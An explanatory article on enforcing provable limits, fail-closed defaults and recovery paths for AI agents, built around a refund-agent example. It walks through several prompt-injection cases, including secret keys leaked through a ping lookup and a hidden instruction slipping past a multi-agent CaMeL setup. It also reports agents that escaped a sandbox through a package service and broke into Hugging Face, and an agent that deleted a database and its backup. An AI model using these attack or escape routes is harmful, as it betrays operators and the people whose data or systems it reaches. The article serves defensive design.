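# Provable limits, fail-closed defaults and recovery paths for AI systems

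## What limits, fail-closed defaults and recovery paths are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending email, editing files or moving money. Its designers can set limits that do not depend on the model behaving well. They write down what must never happen, put a mechanism outside the model that checks each action against that rule, decide beforehand what the mechanism does when a check fails, and prepare a way to return to normal operation. The approach comes from computer security and industrial safety engineering, which have long built dependable systems from unreliable parts.

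A shop might let an agent handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays money back. The shop wants it to pay at most €200 per refund and €2,000 a day, and only to the payment method the customer originally used. The easiest approach is to write those conditions into the agent's instructions and choose a well-trained model, and this will usually work.

### Why instructions and training give no guarantee

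A language model only produces text, and the software around it does the rest. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes the loop this software runs. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The loop ends when the model replies in ordinary text instead. A request to run a tool is called a tool call, and it is a structured message that names a function and its arguments. For the shop, a tool call might name a refund function and give an order number, an amount and a destination.

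The same loop also lets strangers give the model instructions. Whatever a tool returns is added to the conversation beside the shop's own instructions, and the model may follow instructions it finds there. This is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. A customer could similarly hide a line in a complaint saying that the manager has agreed to €5,000 on a new card. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with queries that keep data apart from commands. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it uses all its input to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C therefore thinks nobody may ever fix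 the weakness completely.

Training narrows it a lot. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, so the low rate per attempt offered little protection against a patient attacker. The later Claude Opus 5 did far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

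Zero out of 129 is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also look for attacks that work rather than choosing at random. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, though some caution is warranted because the benchmark is a security vendor's own. Training on more injection attacks doesn't always help either, and in research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), it left agents easier to hijack.

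Even without an attacker, a model can misread an order number or pursue an objective its developers did not intend. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concludes that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and block prohibited actions at the boundary, whatever caused them.

Whether a payment exceeds a fixed sum has a definite answer, while spotting a cleverly disguised instruction is open-ended because the attacker can always think of another disguise. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes a purchasing agent with a ceiling of $50,000 per invoice. If the agent proposes to approve $1,200,000, whether or not it has been fooled, ordinary code compares the two numbers and discards the request before any call goes out. The code can make this comparison only because the request arrives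 as a tool call with a typed amount. If the agent had instead written a sentence asking someone to approve the invoice, another language model would have had to interpret it, and that model could also be fooled.

David C suggests judging the impact of prompt injection by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the shop relies on instructions alone, the attacker could send out everything in the payment account. With an enforced limit, the attacker could send at most €2,000 a day, and only to cards and accounts that had already paid the shop, so the shop can decide whether that risk is acceptable.

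In an experiment, Alhindi restricted each agent to the tools its job needed. The share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection benchmark, fell from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. Alhindi used gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the 48% is weak evidence about current models. But the fall came from the permissions, with no retraining. Alhindi also acknowledges that a permission check cannot catch a wrong action that the agent is permitted to take. An agent with the right to approve invoices can approve a false one, and the refund agent can pay €150 to a customer who is owed nothing.

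### Authority and ability

People often describe designs like these as "bounded capability", but "capability" has two meanings. In computer security, a capability is something a program holds. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may have access to a named object. AEGIS's *Article I — Bounded Capability*, part of one project's published doctrine for governing AI, uses the word in a similar sense, to mean a register of permitted actions. In AI research, the word more often means what a system is able to do. The forum post *Bounded AI might be viable* describes a search for a "Goldilocks Zone" in a space with one dimension for each such capability.

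Authority is what a system is permitted and enabled to do, and ability is what it could do if nothing stopped it. The model behind the refund agent may well be able to write excellent fraudulent email, but without a tool for sending mail it has no authority to send it. A ten-line script with the password to the shop's bank account has little ability but a lot of authority. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) similarly argues that, in systems built from several agents, a powerful planner that cannot execute anything may be acceptable, while a weak executor with excessive permissions may be dangerous.

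The two bounds also need different evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, distinguishes between claiming that a system could cause serious harm but is restricted from doing so and claiming that it could not cause such harm however anyone modified it. In the paper's example, the restriction claim needs two further promises, that nobody will alter the system to lift the restriction and that nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A thief would run the weights without the shop's checks, whereas a model that lacked the ability to cause the harm would still lack it after being stolen.

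The same paper classifies trained refusals under the inability claim, which seems too generous, because a model that refuses to do something can still do it if an attacker finds the right words. Instructions are an even weaker limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that a warning in the prompt does not reduce what an agent's process can reach.

### Limit, gate, default and recovery path

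A limit is a precise statement of what the system must never do or exceed. For the shop, let *a* be the amount requested, *S* the total already refunded today, *d* the destination and *d₀* the payment method on the original order. A refund is permissible only if

*a* ≤ 200, *S* + *a* ≤ 2,000 and *d* = *d₀*.

A program can look up or compute every term, which it could not do for "refund only customers who deserve it". A body of theory covers which properties a mechanism can enforce at all. A system's policy is the set of machine-readable rules that express its limits.

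The gate is the mechanism outside the model that checks each action before it takes effect. It is also called a reference monitor, shield or guardrail. In the shop, only the gate holds the password to the payment provider, so the agent can pay only through the gate. Suppose the day's refunds stand at €1,900 and the agent requests €150. The amount is under €200, but the new total would be €2,050, so the gate refuses. The gate must keep its own count of *S* and read the order records itself, because a figure supplied by the agent might come from an attacker's email. The limit holds only if those records, the gate's code, the policy and the operating system underneath, together called the trusted base, all work correctly.

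If the order database does not respond, the gate cannot tell whether the refund is going to the original card, so the limit alone does not determine what happens next. The gate therefore needs a default for errors and doubtful cases, which is either to refuse the action (fail-closed) or to allow it (fail-open). AEGIS's *Article V — Deny by Default* requires refusal whenever an evaluation cannot finish. That is easy to accept for refunds, because a customer who waits until the afternoon loses little, but the choice is harder when stopping the action also causes harm.

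After a refusal, someone still has to handle the customer's request. The recovery path is the prepared way to return to normal operation after a refusal, fault or mistake. For the shop, it might be a queue where staff see each refused request with the reason, and a restart routine that rebuilds *S* from the payment provider's records before the gate opens again. It also has to cover refunds that passed every check but were wrong. The shop cannot reverse a completed payment by restoring yesterday's state, so it needs what engineers call compensation, a new action that offsets the payment, such as an invoice to the customer.

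*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of the literature on open agentic systems, recommends specifying recovery at deployment instead of improvising it after an incident. A practitioner's anecdote in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates why. An agent deleted a production database and then its backup, and it needed no additional permission for the second deletion. Only the operator had distinguished between the data and the spare copy. The anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a backup the agent can delete is not much of a recovery path.

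### Where the ideas come from

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could safely let people with different security clearances share one computer. It assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run their own programs. It proposed a gate called the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson found that Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet these requirements. It suspended the hardware's memory checks during much of its own work on a user's behalf, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse.

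Anderson was also sceptical of the "tiger teams" that tested security by trying to break in, because a team's failure left the system's security unknown. By the same reasoning, 129 failed attacks on a language model leave its security unknown.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* in effect treats the model as the malicious user. An incident from July 2026 shows why the check has to run every time. OpenAI was evaluating agents in isolated environments, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. The environments blocked direct connections to the internet but allowed access to a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents got around the block when they found that this service would make outside requests for them, and they went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

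Three years after Anderson, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles in their 1975 paper, and four of them recur throughout work on limiting agents:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the protection small and simple. The refund gate should be a page of code that a reviewer can read in one sitting.
- Fail-safe defaults: allow nothing that nobody has granted. A newly added payment function stays closed to the agent until someone opens it.
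- Complete mediation: check every access. A second route to the payment provider, perhaps an old administration tool, would make the gate worthless.
- Least privilege: give each program only the authority its job needs. The refund agent has no business reading payroll.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. The example is also useful because the door must keep thieves out while still letting people escape a fire.

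In safety engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A train's air brakes, for example, clamp on when the pressure drops, so a burst hose stops the train. The AEGIS project applies this idea to AI by declaring refusal to be the safe state, though no test supports that choice. Refusal suits an AI agent that handles refunds better than it suits a drone, which cannot just stop in mid-air and needs a simple, verified fallback controller to take over and land it.

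### What "mathematically enforced" can mean

Limits in such designs are sometimes described as mathematically enforced. At minimum, this means that the rule is written in a formal language, over a fixed vocabulary of actions, so that every request has one right answer. The refund limit meets this standard, but "Do not share sensitive data" does not, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. Even when a rule is exact, a bug in the gate can cause it to apply the rule incorrectly.

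On a stronger reading, someone has proved that the mechanism applies the rule. Anderson already asked for a proof that the model of the system is secure and a demonstration that the real system matches it. The operating-system kernel seL4, on which Alhindi built, has machine-checked proofs that its code implements its specification and that a component can change only what its permissions cover. The proofs assume correct hardware and a correct start-up, and they do not cover information leaks through timing.

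*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes this furthest. It proposes hardware that refuses to run any program without a proof that the program meets the required specification. It argues that people could accept proofs from an AI they do not trust, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was hard. The argument is good, but it covers only what is in the specification, which people still have to write. If a shop typed a limit of €2,000 when it meant €200, a proof that the gate enforces the €2,000 limit would still pass.

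The phrase can also refer to a numerical bound on risk, meaning that the probability of a violation stays below a given figure under stated assumptions. In cryptography, for example, an attacker who makes one random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and the design is sound as long as nobody finds a better method than guessing. The 2.0% that Gray Swan measured for Claude Opus 5 summarises only the attacks that somebody tried, so it is not a bound of this kind. A second language model used as the gate may catch most bad requests, but without an exact statement of what it will refuse, there is nothing to prove and there are no assumptions from which to derive a bound.

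## Writing a limit as a rule a machine can check

The shop's limits on refunds fit in one sentence. To turn that sentence into a rule, someone has to decide what each word refers to, where the gate will get each value, and what it must store between requests.

### Kinds of limit

A gate can check the €200 ceiling from the request alone. Most other limits depend on what happened earlier, so the gate has to keep a record.

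| Limit on | Example for the refund agent | What the gate must keep |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | No refund above €200 | Nothing |
| A running total | No more than €2,000 in a day | The day's total |
| The order of events | No refund before the agent has looked up the order | The orders looked up so far |
| The flow of information | No outside email that draws on both a stranger's text and customer records | Where each message and document came from |
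| Resources | No more than 50 tool calls per complaint | The number of calls |

A well-formed request can still break a limit, so systems such as *LEANGUARD* (2026) also consult stored records and earlier actions.

Limits on information flow need the most bookkeeping. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write them in Datalog, a logic language developed for database queries. Their rules mark an item as tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends on anything tainted, and they mark secrets in the same way. The gate blocks any outgoing message that carries both marks. For example, it would block an email that draws on both a stranger's document and a confidential file, but allow one based only on a public web page.

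Resource limits are much simpler, since the gate only has to count. They are worth having because runaway resource consumption is one of the recurring failures of deployed agents listed in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026).

### The refund policy as a formula

The three conditions on the amount *a*, the day's total *S* and the destination *d* need two additions. The original payment method depends on the order *o*, so it becomes *d₀*(*o*), and the gate keeps a set *L* of the orders the agent has successfully looked up. It permits a refund only if

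0 < *a* ≤ 200, *S* + *a* ≤ 2,000, *d* = *d₀*(*o*) and *o* ∈ *L*.

After each permitted refund the gate adds *a* to *S*, and after each successful lookup it adds the order to *L*.

The condition *o* ∈ *L* is a temporal rule, meaning a rule about the order of events. In temporal logic it reads

always (refund(*o*) → once lookup(*o*)),

where "once" means "at some earlier point". The gate doesn't need the agent's lookup for its own checks, because it reads the order records itself. The rule is there to stop the agent from choosing an amount without having seen the order.

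The rule needs the condition 0 < *a* because a "refund" of −€500 is also below €200. If the gate accepted it, *S* would fall by 500, which would allow another €500 of real refunds.

"A day" also needs a precise definition. If the gate keeps one total per calendar date, the agent can pay out €2,000 at 23:59 and another €2,000 at 00:01. If the shop means any 24-hour period, the gate has to store the time of every refund. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses calendar days for a similar cap on transfers and takes the date from a trusted clock, so that the agent cannot supply its own.

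The formula also has gaps that were harder to see in the original sentence. It doesn't limit the refund to the price of the order or prevent a second refund on the same order, so a customer who paid €30 could receive €200 twice. The shop would surely want both limits, but it never asked for them.

### What a gate can and cannot enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a system step by step and halt it before a forbidden step. The monitor observes only the current run, so the policy has to judge each run without comparing it to other possible runs. The monitor cannot predict later steps, so it has to stop a run that is unacceptable now, even if a later step would have corrected the problem. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, since otherwise it would never reject it.

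Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. They require that nothing bad ever happens. Every violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterward can repair it. All four conditions on refunds are safety properties.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer with a valid claim getting a refund. However long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive tomorrow, so the gate can never declare a violation. Halting the agent would only make the refund less likely. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but a seller who does nothing still complies.

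Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. The rule "Answer every complaint within 48 hours" is violated at a definite moment, but a gate cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the gate halts the agent. So although Schneider showed that every policy a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property, such a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. If the deadline counted the agent's steps instead of hours, the gate could enforce it by halting the agent in time, although the complaint would still be unanswered.

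Basin (2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can control from events that it can only observe. For example, when a customer disputes a payment with their bank, the bank may take the money back from the shop. The gate can record this but cannot prevent it. The shop can therefore enforce a limit on refunds that pass through the gate, but not on all the money that returns to customers.

The gate must also recognise the event in every form it can take. Schneider describes a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to store only whether the program has read a file yet, and if it has, the monitor blocks every send. But the rule works only if its author has listed every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

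Limits on information flow are hard to check for a different reason. An email reveals a customer's address if the agent would have written something else had the address been different, but the monitor has access only to the email the agent did write. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule. The Datalog rules of Palumbo and colleagues treat anything the agent has read as a possible influence on what it writes, so they will also block some harmless emails.

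A monitor can enforce more rules if it can alter the stream of actions as well as cut it off. Such a monitor, called an edit automaton, can suppress actions, hold them back, and insert its own. One example is the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. When the payment request arrives, nobody knows whether the confirmation will come. Ray proves that a gate that must decide immediately cannot enforce this rule without also obstructing agents that comply. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. The added power comes from holding actions back, since Ray also shows that being able to replace one action with another does not let a gate enforce any new policies.

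Holding actions back is awkward for a language-model agent, which normally waits for the result of one tool call before making the next. The shop can often avoid this by requiring each refund to be recorded before it is paid. This replaces a liveness property, "record every refund in the accounts afterwards", with a safety property, "pay no refund that is not already in the accounts", which an ordinary gate can enforce.

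A gate never violates a safety property by refusing more actions, so a gate that refuses every refund satisfies the whole policy. A useful specification therefore also includes what the gate must allow, such as a €40 refund to the original card when the agent has looked up the order and the day's total is low.

### Allow-lists and deny-lists

A gate with an allow-list permits only what is on the list, while a gate with a deny-list permits everything that isn't. Only the allow-list follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If the shop connects a new tool that issues gift cards, an agent under a deny-list can use it at once.

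People are also more likely to report a missing entry on an allow-list than one on a deny-list. An allow-list that omits a legitimate action blocks someone's work, and they soon complain. If a deny-list omits a harmful action, the system permits it, and whoever discovers the gap may not want to report it.

Many rule languages combine rules that permit with rules that forbid. In Cedar, Amazon's language for authorisation rules, the gate permits a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Palumbo and colleagues also let a denial override a permission, but leave the operator to choose what happens when no rule matches. In Rego, another widely used language, whoever writes the rules must state the default. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy point out in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) that without a default, a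 request that matches no rule gets the answer "undefined", and the software receiving that answer may let the request through.

An allow-list can let an attack through if one entry is too broad. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it could run ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. Ping first looks up the other computer's name. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file for the agent to read secret keys and put them into that name, so the lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server. An entry that allowed ping only for a few named computers would have stopped this attack.

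### Words and rules that resist formal definition

Some rules use words that a program cannot test for exactly. Ray contrasts two rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check a cap on transfers with arithmetic alone, but to enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, it must recognise personal data, which only a fallible classifier can do. "Harmful" is even harder to test for, because the same message may be harmless to one recipient and dangerous to another.

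The shop could replace the word "sensitive" with something the system can look up, such as whether an employee has labelled the document confidential. The gate can apply that rule exactly, but it will miss every sensitive document that nobody labelled. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) warns that translating a broad requirement into a checkable rule can narrow it to a misleading heuristic, as would happen if "treat customers fairly" became "reply within a day". The alternatives are to ask a person each time or to accept a rule that depends on a fallible detector.

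A system can also leave a requirement untranslated and flag it. In *VIGIL* (2026), a model drafts rules from a fixed set of templates and must answer "Unsupported" when it cannot express a requirement using the actions and facts available to it, so people can see which requirements remain untranslated.

Hand-written checks can leave much of a policy uncovered. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) used an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. Hand-written checks covered 23 of the rules, and the agent never violated those 23. But a version of the policy that was machine-translated into code detected violations of other rules in 167 of 300 tasks.

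Some rule languages cannot express a limit even when it is precise. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) presents a format for access rules in hospitals and universities. The format cannot express quantities, so the €200 limit cannot be written in it. Palumbo and colleagues' Datalog has no built-in support for time, so anyone writing a rate limit in it must handle timestamps manually.

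Ray proves that if a rule language is rich enough to include two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can always tell whether a set of rules ever forbids anything. A program can always tell if the language is restricted so that counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Spending caps like the shop's can be written in this restricted language, as long as the gate keeps a separate total for each date and never subtracts.

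### How often translation goes wrong

The shop can write its four conditions by hand. A company with hundreds of lines of policy will be tempted to have a language model draft the rules. This is much safer than letting a model judge each refund, because people can review the draft before the agent starts work. But the gate will apply any mistake they miss every time, so an attacker who finds one can keep exploiting it.

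Some mistakes come from ambiguous wording, because a formal rule has to pick one reading. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a car assistant with a rule that switching on the air conditioning should close all windows if they are open more than 20%. The translated rule checks each window against the 20% threshold separately. If the four windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, it closes the first two and leaves the fourth open at 10%. "All windows" could also be read as including the fourth, and both readings are defensible.

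Other mistakes grant too much access. In an example from *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), a model asked to let developers read project files might write "project-\*" instead of "project-data/\*", which would open everything whose name begins with "project-". *RAISE* (2026) describes a rule that looks natural but is wrong. The requirement restricted payments by managers to business hours, with an exception concerning the company network. Writing the exception as a separate "permit" rule also let managers on that network pay at any hour. Adding a "permit" rule to a Cedar policy can expand what it allows, which adding a "forbid" rule never does.

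Three studies from 2026 compared direct translation by a model with methods that break the work into smaller, checked steps. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest test, comparing the resulting policy with a reference over every possible request.

| Study | What counted as correct | Direct translation | Stepwise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | Code compiles and passes a style check and tests (372 policies) | 15.3% | 50.3% |
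| Vatsa and colleagues | Policy permits exactly the same requests as the reference (200 cases) | 66.0% | 89.0% |
| Habib and colleagues | Rules match the sentence, apart from minor problems (714 sentences) | 89.5% | 95.7% |

The percentages are not comparable across rows. The 15.3% makes direct translation look worse than it is, because untidy code counted as a failure even if it made the right decisions. The breakdown by type of rule is more informative. Direct translation got only 37.5% of prohibitions right, often because it set a default of "no" but wrote no rule forbidding the action. It also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that had one. A typical error turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. The stepwise method got 87.5% of prohibitions right and kept every ownership condition.

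Real requirements documents are harder to turn into checkable rules than isolated statements. Vatsa and colleagues tested 316 requests derived from documents in healthcare, education and conference management. The directly written policies could express 253 of the requests and decided only 109 of those correctly. Their own method could express 270 and decided 268 of those correctly.

The wording of a request also affects how accurately a model translates it. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested one request for server access in two phrasings, a hundred times each. When the request named the person and his PC, GPT-4.1 translated it correctly 99% of the time. When the request instead used "our Lab Technician" and described what he wanted to do, accuracy fell to 38%, mostly because the model left out the restriction to his own PC. This was a single case, chosen because models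 had trouble with it, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but people do write requests like the second one.

### Reviewing a drafted policy

Checking that a policy is well formed catches few errors of meaning. Habib and colleagues took 120 correct rules and widened each one, for example from a patient's identifier to the whole patient record. Structural tests caught 9.2% of these errors. Another test translated each rule back into English and asked a language model whether the original sentence supported it. This caught 90.8%.

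They then applied this back-translation, along with a few simple checks, to their system's own output. Together, these methods sent 75 of the 714 sentences to a human reviewer, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. If the reviewer corrects all 26, five of the 714 sentences (0.7%) are still wrong. Three of those five had lost a condition, and a permission without its condition is usually too broad.

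In Vatsa and colleagues' system, a reviewer approves small statements one at a time, each shown next to its source sentence. The system uses these statements to calculate "floors", requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", bounds on what it may allow. A solver then checks the finished policy against both and returns a concrete counterexample if the policy violates either. For the shop, the four conditions would form the ceiling. The €40 refund above would lie within a floor, so a policy that refuses everything would fail the check.

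The solver can only work with the vocabulary the reviewer approved. In one example, band members may download an album. If the vocabulary records only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download the album, and no later check can discover the mistake. Human judgement is also an imperfect reference. On the sentences Habib and colleagues used, two annotators sometimes disagreed even on what type of rule a sentence contained (their agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

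A rule can also match the wording of a policy without enforcing its intent. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's policy that requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Their rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation and does not tie it to a particular booking, so a "yes" to one change also satisfies the rule for another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes verifying that a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem.

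Reviewers can examine the formal rule itself. Schneider suggests deriving consequences from it and trying it on scenarios, then looking for results that conflict with the informal requirement. For the refund policy, good scenarios would be a refund of −€500, two large refunds made just before and just after midnight, and a €200 refund on a €30 order.

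## Checking every action of a software agent before it runs

A written policy has no effect until the gate applies it to each tool call, before any tool runs.

### From request to record

Suppose the refund agent has paid out €1,200 today and now asks to refund €40 on an order, to the card the customer paid with. A gate built like *LEANGUARD* would handle the request in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call and treats every value in it as unverified.
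2. It gathers facts from sources the agent cannot write to. It reads the order's payment method from the shop's database, and it takes the day's total and the list of earlier lookups from its own log.
3. It evaluates the policy. The amount is under €200, the new total would be €1,240, the destination matches the order, and the agent has looked the order up.
4. It permits the refund, notes in its log that a payment is about to go out, and only then calls the payment provider. If any condition had failed, no request would have reached the provider, and the agent would have received a refusal in place of a result.
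5. It records whether the payment succeeded, failed or ended in an unknown state, because later decisions depend on it.

The second step protects the gate from false claims that the agent may believe. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested agents on a simulated airline customer who gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline's rules forbid. The agents handled the case correctly in all 16 runs with gates that read the reservation itself, and in at most one run of 16 without gates.

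The gate must also verify a person's approval. Under the airline rule described earlier, a customer's "yes" to one booking change also counted as consent to another. *LEANGUARD* ties each confirmation to one exact action, its arguments and the state of the database at that moment, and each confirmation works only once. But something still has to turn the customer's words into a confirmation, and the language model that did this in the experiments sometimes made mistakes.

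The gate can check only the calls that pass through it. *Progent*, a 2025 system for controlling agents' privileges, can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent, but the proxy misses any tool built into the agent. Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee about an agent that opens a raw network connection outside the software they monitor. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a gate may consist of several checkpoints, such as a tool gateway and a network proxy, as long as together they cover every relevant action and nothing can bypass them.

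Some tools are also too general to check. A checker can inspect the amount and destination of a refund call, but a command line accepts any program the agent writes. In its tests, *LEANGUARD* refused 2,728 general shell commands because it could not determine what they would do. A designer can avoid many such refusals by giving the agent narrow tools, such as one that deletes a named temporary file.

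### Two refunds at once

A busy shop may run several agents, so two requests can arrive almost together. For example, two agents might each request €100 when the day's total is €1,900.

| Order of events | Total in the gate's records |
|---|---|
| The gate reads the total for the first agent's request and permits it | €1,900 |
| The gate reads the total for the second agent's request and permits it | €1,900 |
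| The first payment goes through | €2,000 |
| The second payment goes through | €2,100 |

Both decisions were correct for the total the gate had read. The limit failed because time passed between checking the total and updating it, which programmers call a race condition.

The gate can prevent the race by reserving money before paying it. It keeps two figures: *S*, the amount already paid today, and *R*, the amount reserved for payments still under way. It permits a refund of *a* only if

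*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ 2,000,

and it adds *a* to *R* in the same step. For the first request, 1,900 + 0 + 100 = 2,000, so the gate permits it and *R* becomes 100. For the second, 1,900 + 100 + 100 = 2,100, so the gate refuses it, even though no money has left the account yet.

The check and the reservation must be one indivisible operation, which ordinary databases can provide. Otherwise both requests could read *R* = 0 before either makes its reservation, and the race would now occur between the check and the reservation. If the shop runs several copies of the gate, they must share the same *S* and *R*.

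When a payment succeeds, the gate moves its amount from *R* to *S*. When a payment definitely fails, the gate subtracts the amount from *R*. If the connection is lost, the customer may or may not have received the money, so *LEANGUARD* keeps the reservation and does not retry automatically. This may tie up €100 of the day's budget for a payment that never happened. But if the payment did go through, releasing the reservation could put the shop over its limit, and a retry could pay the customer twice.

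### Rules about a single call

The simplest gates check each call mainly by its name and arguments. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a family member, the gate asks the user to confirm. The gate can also stop the agent, run a prepared action instead, or have the model re-examine its plan. The last of these four responses is the weakest because it is the only one that depends on the model's judgement.

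Wang and colleagues wrote rules that caught more than 90% of unsafe code runs and added only milliseconds of delay. They based the rules on descriptions of the same risks used in the test, so the figure doesn't show how well the rules would work against an unforeseen risk. When a language model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, they caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

A fixed set of rules suits the refund agent, which does one job. A general assistant may summarise email and then book flights, and a policy loose enough for both jobs would stop few attacks on either. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. The policy lists permitted calls and conditions on their arguments, and the gate blocks everything else.

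In their example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so the assistant now needs permission to read mail and post messages. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant read both the useful request and the malicious one as text during the task, and a language model that updates the policy might accept either.

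Shi and colleagues deal with this by having a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, compare each proposed policy with the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* permits. If

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

the new policy *P*′ permits nothing that *P* did not, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account would pass automatically, while adding a tool for sending email would not. The model can therefore write a bad update, but it cannot quietly give the agent new permissions.

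The protection then depends on who approves expansions of the policy. In the main experiments, an automatic approver imitated a careless user by accepting every expansion, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. With the initial policy alone, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from writing a narrow policy before the agent had read anything untrusted. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, but that share would probably be higher on tasks that require the agent to change its plan, which few AgentDojo tasks do.

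### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. This privileged model sees only the user's request, while a quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the policy before it runs.

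For the shop, the privileged model might write a short program that fetches a complaint, uses the quarantined model to extract the order number, looks up the order and refunds its price to the payment method on record. A line hidden in the complaint could cause the quarantined model to return the wrong order number, but it could not make the agent email the customer list, because the program contains no such step and the privileged model never reads the complaint.

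Untrusted text can still influence which of the planned steps run. If the program pays for damaged goods and refuses other claims, a customer can get a payment by lying about the damage. The policy still matters too, because a good plan can run with a wrong order number or an inflated amount.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the protection can disappear when agents give each other instructions. They built a system with one agent that coordinates the work, one that reads a database and one that sends messages, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to also send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its own planning model, but pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging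 agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the outside email to its program.

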